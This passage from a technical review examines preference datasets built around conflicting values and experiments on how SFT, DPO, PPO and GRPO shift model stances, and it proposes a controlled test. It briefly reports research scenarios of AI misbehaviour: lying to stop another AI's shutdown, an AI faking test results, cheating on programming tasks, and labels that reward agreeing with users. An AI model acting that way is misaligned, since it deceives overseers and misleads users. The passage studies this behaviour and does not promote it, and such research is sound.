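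Independent samples probably failed because GPT-4o often had no difference in values to judge. It broke ties at random, so many labels would have been as arbitrary as those on the kitten names.

The same judge labelled the training data and graded the trained models. The experiment therefore shows that a model could learn the preferences in the pairs, but not that people would notice the change. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested negatively correlated sampling on only two scales of values.

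### What Community Alignment contains

The released dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Each comparison is a choice among four responses, so it can supply three preference pairs. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses. In the first turn of a conversation, one response is the default answer and the other three come from negatively correlated sampling. In later turns, all four do.

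Half of the annotators completed at least 26 conversations, compared with a median of six in PRISM, so researchers can study how one person's choices relate to each other. Annotators answered some prepared prompts and wrote others themselves, on subjects such as family, religion or work.

The prompts with ten or more annotators are the most useful for finding contested pairs, but they come from the prepared set. The instructions for generating that set excluded politics, human rights, and physical and mental health. An annotator could have written their own prompt about a father with dementia, but probably nobody else judged the responses. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a later multi-country dataset, used only the annotators' own prompts in its comparison with Community Alignment, because the prepared ones may not raise clear questions of value.

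### Prompts built around a conflict

A developer can instead choose two values and write a prompt in which they conflict. The values can come from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and opposed ones across from each other. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses 12 pairs from opposite sides of the circle, such as power and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people).

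In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built the Value Conflict Dilemma set around four contrasts: taking or avoiding risks, competing or collaborating, immediate or delayed rewards, and intuitive or analytical decisions. GPT-4o wrote 4,652 scenarios with two to five options each, and marked which side of the contrast each option represents. Its instructions were to make the situations realistic and the options attractive, and not to name the preference in the question. People who checked 200 scenarios agreed with about 98% of the markings. They did not say which options they preferred, so the check can't show whether the choices were hard.

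These data support a kind of training in which neither answer is rejected. Let y₊ and y₋ be opposing answers to scenario x, and let p₊ and p₋ be instructions that state the preference behind each. The loss is

−λ₊ log π_θ(y₊ | x, p₊) − λ₋ log π_θ(y₋ | x, p₋)

The weights λ₊ and λ₋ set how much each side counts, and equal weights worked best in the test where models had to select every matching option. The next table shows how accurately a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model chose one option that fits the stated preference.

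| Training | First side of each contrast | Opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 64% |
| SFT on the first side only | 85% | 35% |
| DPO on both sides | 78% | 74% |
| Paired loss on both sides | 88% | 82% |

Training on one side made the model much worse at following the other. The paired loss avoided this, although its average lead over DPO shrank from nine points here to about two on larger Qwen and Llama models. These results measure how well a model follows a stated preference, so they don't show what it would advise a user who states none.

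Short options also make poor training responses for a chatbot. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes turning scenarios about conflicting values into roughly 137 pairs for each of Schwartz's values, with only one response in each pair strongly expressing the value. Models trained on the first versions of these pairs gave very brief answers that ignored the tradeoff, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand both responses into full advice before using them for DPO.

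Other collections are used only to test models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had three models write user requests that brought the values in each pair into conflict. They also wrote versions in which the user already leaned towards one value, which made a neutral reply less satisfactory. Twelve models then answered the requests, and Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value.

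Of about 300,000 distinct requests, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, but only about 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of them. So models may respond similarly even when a prompt involves two conflicting values. But when their scores on a value had a standard deviation of at least 1.5, at least two answers must have been three or more points apart. A developer could pair those answers and ask people to judge between them.

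*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AIRiskDilemmas, a dataset of choices an AI system might face itself. The researchers started with 1,040 simple questions, such as whether the model would lie to keep another AI from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question into ten detailed dilemmas, and the researchers kept 3,000 at random. In one, an AI has faked test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients.

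ConflictScope (2025) also generates conflicts between values to test models. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) notes that ConflictScope's results depend on the answer format. Models shifted from "protective" towards "personal" values when they no longer had to choose between two options.

| Resource | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 233,319 choices among four responses | Training, with human preferences |
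| Value Conflict Dilemma | 4,652 scenarios with marked options | Training and testing, without human preferences |
| *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* | About 137 pairs per value | Training, with the target value deciding the label |
| *Stress-Testing Model Specs* | Over 300,000 user requests | Testing |
| AIRiskDilemmas | 3,000 dilemmas with two actions | Testing |
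| ConflictScope | Generated value conflicts | Testing |

### From a vague request to a tradeoff pair

Suppose a developer starts with the request "Any advice about my mum getting older?" Most models would suggest regular visits, health checks and a talk about her wishes. Two such answers may differ in warmth or length, but they would reflect nearly the same values.

The developer decides to set independence against safety. These correspond to self-direction and security, which are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. A first revision reads, "My mum is 84 and has fallen twice. Should she move into a care home?" This is more specific, but a good answer could serve both values by recommending handrails, an alarm and a visiting carer.

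Generated dilemmas often lack a real conflict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports checking each of its generated dilemmas with a logic program and finding that a person could fulfil both duties at once in 15.4% of them.

The developer therefore adds facts that rule out the easy compromises: "My mum is 84, lives alone and has a clear mind. She has fallen twice this year. She already has handrails and an alarm, and we can't afford more care at home. A care home has offered her a room, and I have to answer by Friday. She wants to stay where she is, but she'd move if I insisted. Should I insist?"

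The first drafts of the two answers differ in quality as well as values, so the developer rewrites them.

| | Independence first | Safety first |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | "Freedom is everything! Never let anyone take it from her." | A 120-word list of the dangers of falling, with tips on choosing a care home |
| Final version | "I wouldn't insist. Another fall could kill her, and you might blame yourself if it did. But she understands that danger and would rather face it than give up her home and her routines. It is her life, so I would refuse the room and support her choice." | "I would insist. She would lose her home and her routines, and she might resent you for it. But another fall could kill her, and at home nobody would be there to help. Her safety matters most, so I would accept the room and press her to go." |

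Both final answers have four sentences and 48 words, and each states the main drawback of its advice before the reasons for it. A few readers should now rate the clarity and accuracy of each answer without saying which advice they prefer. If one answer scores higher, the pair needs to be matched again.

At least ten other people then choose between the answers, with separate buttons for "either would do" and "I can't choose". If nearly everyone picks the same answer, the developer can change a fact in the scenario to make the choice harder. A single fall would strengthen the case for staying at home, while a night spent on the floor would strengthen the case for moving. Before training, the developer should expand both answers to the length users expect, check that they still match, and keep every vote.

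### Objections to staged pairs

Staged conflicts may not resemble what people ask. One request in the stress test is for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%. Few users would ever put a model in the scenario where an AI discovers faked trial results. Training on such scenarios might teach a model how to handle tests without changing its everyday advice.

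Developers can avoid some of this problem by starting with real dilemmas. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) introduces 1,618 of them from an online advice forum, with people's moral judgements. There is little evidence that generated dilemmas are realistic. *GYROval* (2026) describes a check that compared DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas written by GPT-4, with 30 Reddit posts. The dataset's creators judged the results themselves.

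In the Meta survey, ordinary prompts divided people when the responses differed in values, so developers may not need dramatic dilemmas to find disagreement. However, the participants were judging answers to other people's requests and might have chosen differently for their own.

Forcing a choice can also create a preference where none exists. Mahajan and colleagues gave 24 models the AIRiskDilemmas scenarios with two extra answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Llama models mostly still picked an action, but some 8-billion-parameter Mistral models gave a neutral answer almost every time. People may also want neither answer about the care home, and adding a balanced third response, as the Meta survey did, would help reveal whether they do.

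A model asked for diverse values may also write caricatures. One of Llama's replies to the procrastinating user began, "As someone who values productivity," which is not how a helpful friend would talk. Caricature may also explain the lectures about sustainability that Community Alignment's annotators disliked, and the popularity of the default answer in the survey, if people found the other answers less natural. In either case, people may have voted against a response because of how it expressed a value rather than the value itself.

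Zhang, Milli and colleagues selected the survey responses by hand, looking for sets that were distinct but equally plausible. For the dataset, they told the model not to open with phrases such as "As a X", but they couldn't check every response by hand.

Contrasting answers can also come from human writing. *CommunityBench* (2026) describes building sets of them from real Reddit comments, chosen to cover a range of popularity and emotional tone. These comments are less likely to be a model's idea of what some group believes. But comments can differ in tone without differing in values. The method also rejects comments that an automatic measure rates as too similar in meaning, so it could discard two answers about the care home that differ only in whether to insist.

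## Whether harder pairs change the model's values

Developers who collect pairs with competing values usually hope that training on them will change the positions the model takes. Bhatia and colleagues call this change "value drift". A few experiments, including theirs, have measured it, but they varied how far the two responses differ in values or which side the labels favour, not how hard the pairs are to judge.

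### Measuring value drift

One method is to ask a model open questions before and after training and classify its answers. Bhatia and colleagues used their set of 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics. The model writes five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, is neutral or opposes it. The model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities, and the drift is the later stance minus the earlier one. The figures in this example are invented.

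| Stance on immigration | Before training | After training | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Oppose | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The three drifts always add up to zero, and support that starts at 0.30 can rise by at most 0.70. Small drifts may be due to chance. If the drift had a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, the average over 50 questions would have a margin of error of about 0.08.

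The classification seems fairly reliable. Two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o's classifications on 92% of 100 answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's classifications matched GPT-4o's on 93% of 25,000.

Another method compares a model's answers with those of groups in an opinion survey. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used multiple-choice questions from US surveys by the Pew Research Center. (This is not the team that modelled ties.) They kept the questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and defined

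agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the number of times the model picks group 1's majority answer and group 2's. If it picks the Democrats' answer to 72 questions, the Republicans' to 24 and neither group's to 4, its agreement with Democrats is 72 / 96, or 0.75.

Researchers can also give a model dilemmas, such as those in AIRiskDilemmas, and rank values by how often the model picks the action that serves each one. This test most closely resembles the choice about the father with dementia. The open questions cover 11 topics, but honesty isn't one of them, so they wouldn't show a change in that choice.

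### How the form of a question alters the result

Liu and colleagues started from base models, which have had no post-training. Before SFT, these models picked the first option listed on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. Anyone who read these answers as political positions would mistake the effect of learning the answer format for value drift.

Rewording a statement helps show whether a model's stance is stable or depends on the phrasing. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) gave a model 72 versions of each of 239 political statements, combining 12 instructions with six wordings, including a negation and a reversal. They sampled 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 per statement. A model that agrees with both a statement and its reversal scores near zero.

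The length of an answer can also affect the values inferred from it. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) had models write different numbers of arguments and inferred their values from the text. Values inferred from five arguments matched those inferred from 10 or 20 less well than the values from 10 and 20 matched each other. If preference training makes answers longer, as it often does, some of the apparent drift may come from length.

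Adding a neutral option can change the results even more. Mahajan and colleagues compared how models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the ranking implied by their choices in AIRiskDilemmas. When both tests forced a choice, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to choose between abstract values, because this removed the weakest preferences. When models could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to about zero or below for many of them, because few clear choices remained.

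Counting only a model's most probable answer can exaggerate or hide a change. If a model's probability of giving the Democrats' answer rose from 45% to 55% on every question, its agreement would go from 0 to 1. A further rise to 95% would leave its agreement at 1.

### What SFT settles first

Preference training starts from a model that already takes positions. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on either WildChat or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written mostly by an older OpenAI model. The models' stances shifted early in this supervised fine-tuning. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutral share by 0.38, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the support share by 0.15.

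The examples had similar leanings. Among those related to the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. WildChat's answers came from ChatGPT, and of the 500 neutral examples the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced view.

Google DeepMind reports a similar pattern in much larger models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal update from 2026, researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models closely resembled the released ones on ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating in programming tasks and behaviour on 50,000 user prompts. The researchers caution against assuming the same of other model families. Google's later training therefore changed these behaviours little, but the comparison does not show whether different preference pairs would have changed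 them more.

SFT matters, but its effects aren't easy to control. The same Google DeepMind team reports in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* that filtering out SFT examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly.

Some leanings also appear before SFT. Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training data and those of the trained models across eight policy issues, and most base models already showed the pattern. This correlation doesn't prove that the data caused the stances. Later preference data contain little that could change these stances by accident. In the DPO data for OLMo 3, an open model, only 1.9% of documents leaned left and 0.4% leaned right.

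### Drift from ordinary preference pairs

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their SFT models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF using proximal policy optimization (PPO), DPO, or simple preference optimization (SimPO). PPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning with a reward model. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and aims to score the chosen response above the rejected one by a fixed margin.

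They conclude that preference training on these datasets causes "minimal to no value drift". Their figures for UltraFeedback are less uniform than that.

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
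| Climate action | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Support for climate action rose by 0.27, which is hard to call minimal when the researchers give 0.38 as an example of a large change during SFT. Other entries are small enough to be due to chance.

The neutral share fell in all nine combinations of topic and method, which suggests that something other than a preference for one side caused the drop. If the SFT model had learned to refuse political questions, and UltraFeedback's labels favour full answers, training would replace some refusals with answers that take a position. The model's stance would then change even if the chosen and rejected responses rarely disagreed about politics.

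Labels can also favor agreement with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human judgements, including Community Alignment, and found that the preferred responses validated the user's claims slightly more often. The effect was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but a model could still learn from many correct claims that agreeing with users earns a reward, and then agree with false claims too.

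### Drift from pairs with opposed stances

To test whether the drifts were small because the responses in each pair were similar, Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that differ in stance. They took 9,453 UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF prompts on the 11 topics and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write one response supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained each model on these pairs in two runs, one with the supporting response always labelled as chosen and the other with the opposing response always labelled as chosen.

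The table shows how much the chosen stance rose in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model that started from WildChat. The last two rows are averages of the published figures for all 11 topics.

| Topic and chosen stance | PPO | SimPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.53 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.46 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.43 | +0.84 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.90 |
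| Climate action, support | +0.05 | +0.24 | +0.44 |
| Climate action, oppose | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.57 |
| All topics, support | 0.00 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| All topics, oppose | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.49 |

DPO can change a model's stances when the pairs contrast them and the labels are consistent. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO amplifies a stance the SFT model already favours but moves the model only partway towards one it rarely takes. The abortion result doesn't fit that account, because DPO made a rare stance dominant. The probability of opposition rose by 0.90, so it must have started at 0.10 or lower and ended at 0.90 or higher.

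On average, this Llama model moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support. The account better fits the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which support rose by an average of 0.44 and opposition by 0.23. In the Llama model, the asymmetry is clearest with SimPO, which raised support on several topics but hardly ever raised opposition.

The ranking of the three methods is less certain than the effect of DPO. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues followed recommended settings for each method, but part of DPO's larger effect may come from the larger steps. They attribute SimPO's modest drifts to its formula, but they varied only the margin it aims for between preferred and rejected responses.

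PPO also changed some stances. In the models first fine-tuned on Alpaca, it raised opposition to climate action by 0.42 and to progressive economic policies by 0.54 when the labels favoured opposing answers. These figures need checking because the paper reports identical drifts for a Llama and a Qwen model, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. If they are right for either model, the effect of PPO depends heavily on the SFT data.

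Results from ordinary pairs also weaken the idea that only a contrast in stance matters. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 on the ordinary pairs in UltraFeedback and by 0.24 on opposed pairs written to favour it. For immigration, the figures were 0.18 and 0.15. On abortion, the opposed pairs had a much larger effect, 0.43 compared with 0.11. Both sets of results appear to come from the same Llama model, which makes them comparable.

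After DPO training on answers that oppose racism, measured support for racism rose by 0.18 and opposition by 0.15. The rise in support is probably a measurement error rather than a change in the model. GPT-4o may have classified some answers that support action against racism as supporting racism itself.

### When the labels represent both sides

People disagree about hard tradeoffs, so consistent labels for them are unrealistic. Liu and colleagues came closer to realistic labels by mixing the opinions of two groups. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They reworded half of the questions 25 times each for training and kept the other half for testing.

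Each dataset had eleven versions, in which the share of examples containing group 1's answer ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Every DPO pair contrasted the two groups' majority answers, so a 50% mixture consists of value contrasts split evenly between the groups. The researchers trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters along five paths. All five started with SFT, and some added DPO, GRPO or both.

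They define amplification as the model's agreement with the larger group minus that group's share of the data. If 60% of the labels match Democrats and the model's agreement with them is 0.75, amplification is 15 percentage points. Average amplification over the uneven mixtures from 10% to 90% can't exceed 25 points. The table averages the published scores over the three models and three comparisons, for training that used balanced data in every stage before the last.

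| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +13 | −9 |

Despite the negative score, the model's answers to the other questions moved towards the larger group, but by less than that group's share would imply. Training on some political questions therefore affected its answers to different ones.

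Part of the amplification comes from counting only the most probable answer. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, the amplification remained but was smaller on every path, especially with SFT alone. It also shrank when models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

For DPO, the formula predicts strong amplification by itself. Suppose a share p of the labels favours answer A over answer B. Training fits them best when the implicit reward gap equals log(p / (1 − p)), which means

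new ratio of A to B = old ratio × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the exponent is 10. If the SFT model was equally likely to give either answer, a 60–40 split in the labels would make A about 58 times as likely as B, giving A a 98% share. Even a 55–45 split would give A 88%. Real training usually stops before reaching these values, but a slight majority among annotators can still become a strong preference in the model.

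### Removing an existing leaning

By the same formula, evenly divided labels leave the old ratio unchanged, as in the earlier example of the father with dementia. SFT on equal numbers of truthful and comforting answers would instead move the model towards giving each kind half the time.

Liu and colleagues found this difference in practice. They used SFT to produce 11 Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each one further on every mixture. A second round of SFT brought all of them to equal agreement when the new data were 40% to 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they started.

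The more extreme models needed a clear majority of opposing labels in DPO to reach equal agreement. The formula gives similar results. With β at 0.1, it takes about 55% opposing labels to bring a nine-to-one ratio back to even, and about 61% for a 99-to-1 ratio.

Paths with GRPO could be harder to reverse, probably because a model that always gives the same answer learns little from GRPO. When DPO came before GRPO, four of the 11 Llama models did not reach equal agreement with any final mixture.

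A reversed leaning can also be easy to undo. Liu and colleagues took models trained in two stages and scaled down the parameter changes from the second stage. In models that the second stage had moved from a Republican to a Democratic leaning, 59% of the Democratic answers flipped back. After the opposite reversal, 48% of the Republican answers did. In models whose leaning had stayed the same, at most 1% of answers flipped.

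### Value contrast without difficulty

These experiments show that pairs with a value contrast can change a model's stances, but they don't show that difficult pairs do. In Bhatia and colleagues' opposed pairs, the chosen response always took the same side on a given topic. A reward model could learn that rule quickly and give the pairs large margins. No one voted on the pairs, so we don't know how many people would have hesitated.

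Liu and colleagues vary how evenly the labels divide in their data mixtures, which is closer to contested pairs. But the responses are survey options, and the labels come from the majority answers of whole groups. On many questions, Democrats and Republicans gave similar distributions of answers, even though their most common answers differed.

Their results still suggest that if hard tradeoffs were added to DPO data and the votes divided evenly, the model would mostly keep its existing leaning. If one side had a modest but consistent majority, the model might move far towards that side. Either way, the training would not make the model give the two answers in the proportions that people chose them.

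Near-ties should affect a model's values less, because the two responses rarely differ in the values they express. The labels can still consistently favour one style, as they did in the ordinary pairs that may have taught models to refuse less.

### A direct test

No published study seems to have chosen pairs by active selection and then measured the trained model's stances. The closest evidence concerns how to handle disagreement among raters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate responses to prompts related to gender. Ratings of the same response differed in 85% of cases. The researchers trained seven models with DPO on several versions of the data, including one with every individual rating, one with the majority rating, and one with only the cases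 of full agreement.

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity in the models' answers by about 53% more than using only the majority rating did. But each response had about three ratings, so keeping them all also provided up to three times as many training labels. Toxicity is a narrower outcome than a stance, because most people want less of it.

A direct test could start with 2,000 prompts that call for a judgement about values. A model would write eight answers to each, some sampled independently and some with an instruction to vary the values they express. The same model would write every answer because Liu and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's political leaning from its answers to mathematics problems. Researchers would then take four pairs of answers to each prompt, one for each training set. The examples use the question of whether to insist that an 84-year-old mother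 move into a care home.

| Training set | Pair taken from each prompt | Possible pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | A proposal for a family meeting, or questions to ask the care home |
| Low margin | The two answers that a reward model scores most alike | Two balanced summaries |
| Contested | The pair with the most evenly divided strong votes | The same advice as a list or as a paragraph |
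| Value contrast | Two answers of equal quality that readers rate furthest apart in values | Refuse the room, or insist on the move |

All four sets would contain the same prompts, so a difference between the trained models could not come from one set having more political questions. Some pairs would be both contested and contrasting in values. These are the most likely to be hard tradeoffs, so the researchers should also analyse them separately.

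Ten people would vote on every selected pair, for a total of 20,000 votes per set. Finding the contested pairs would take additional votes beforehand, and these couldn't be reused as final votes because some pairs split a small panel only by chance. If the search used five votes on each of four candidate pairs per prompt, it would add 40,000 votes, so the contested set would need three times as many votes as the random one. A fair comparison would therefore include a second random set with three pairs per prompt, which would also need 60,000 votes.

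Researchers also need to control for the direction of the votes. If 70% of votes in the value-contrast set favoured independence over safety and 52% did in the contested set, the first set would probably cause more drift whether or not difficulty mattered. Researchers could draw a subset from each set so that the share of votes favouring independence is the same in both.

They should also train a second model on each set with all the labels reversed. Suppose support for independence rises by 0.12 with the original labels and falls by 0.04 with the reversed ones. Half the difference between these changes, 0.08, comes from the direction of the labels. Their average, 0.04, comes from something both runs share, such as a general move away from neutral answers.

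Every run should use the same training method and learning rate, and the experiment should start from at least two SFT models with different leanings. Repeating each run several times would show how much the results vary by chance. The tests should include dilemmas with a balanced option and open questions in several wordings, and should record full probabilities wherever the format allows. The questions should cover both values that the training prompts raise and values that they don't. With 550 questions and the same assumed spread as before, the difference between two models would have a margin of error of roughly 0.035, not counting variation between training runs.

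If the value-contrast set shifted the model's stances more than the random set did, but the contested set did not, developers who want to change values would have little reason to select for difficulty. If the contested set also shifted them more than the random set did, the next step would be to remove the contested pairs whose responses differ only in form or clarity and see whether the effect grows.
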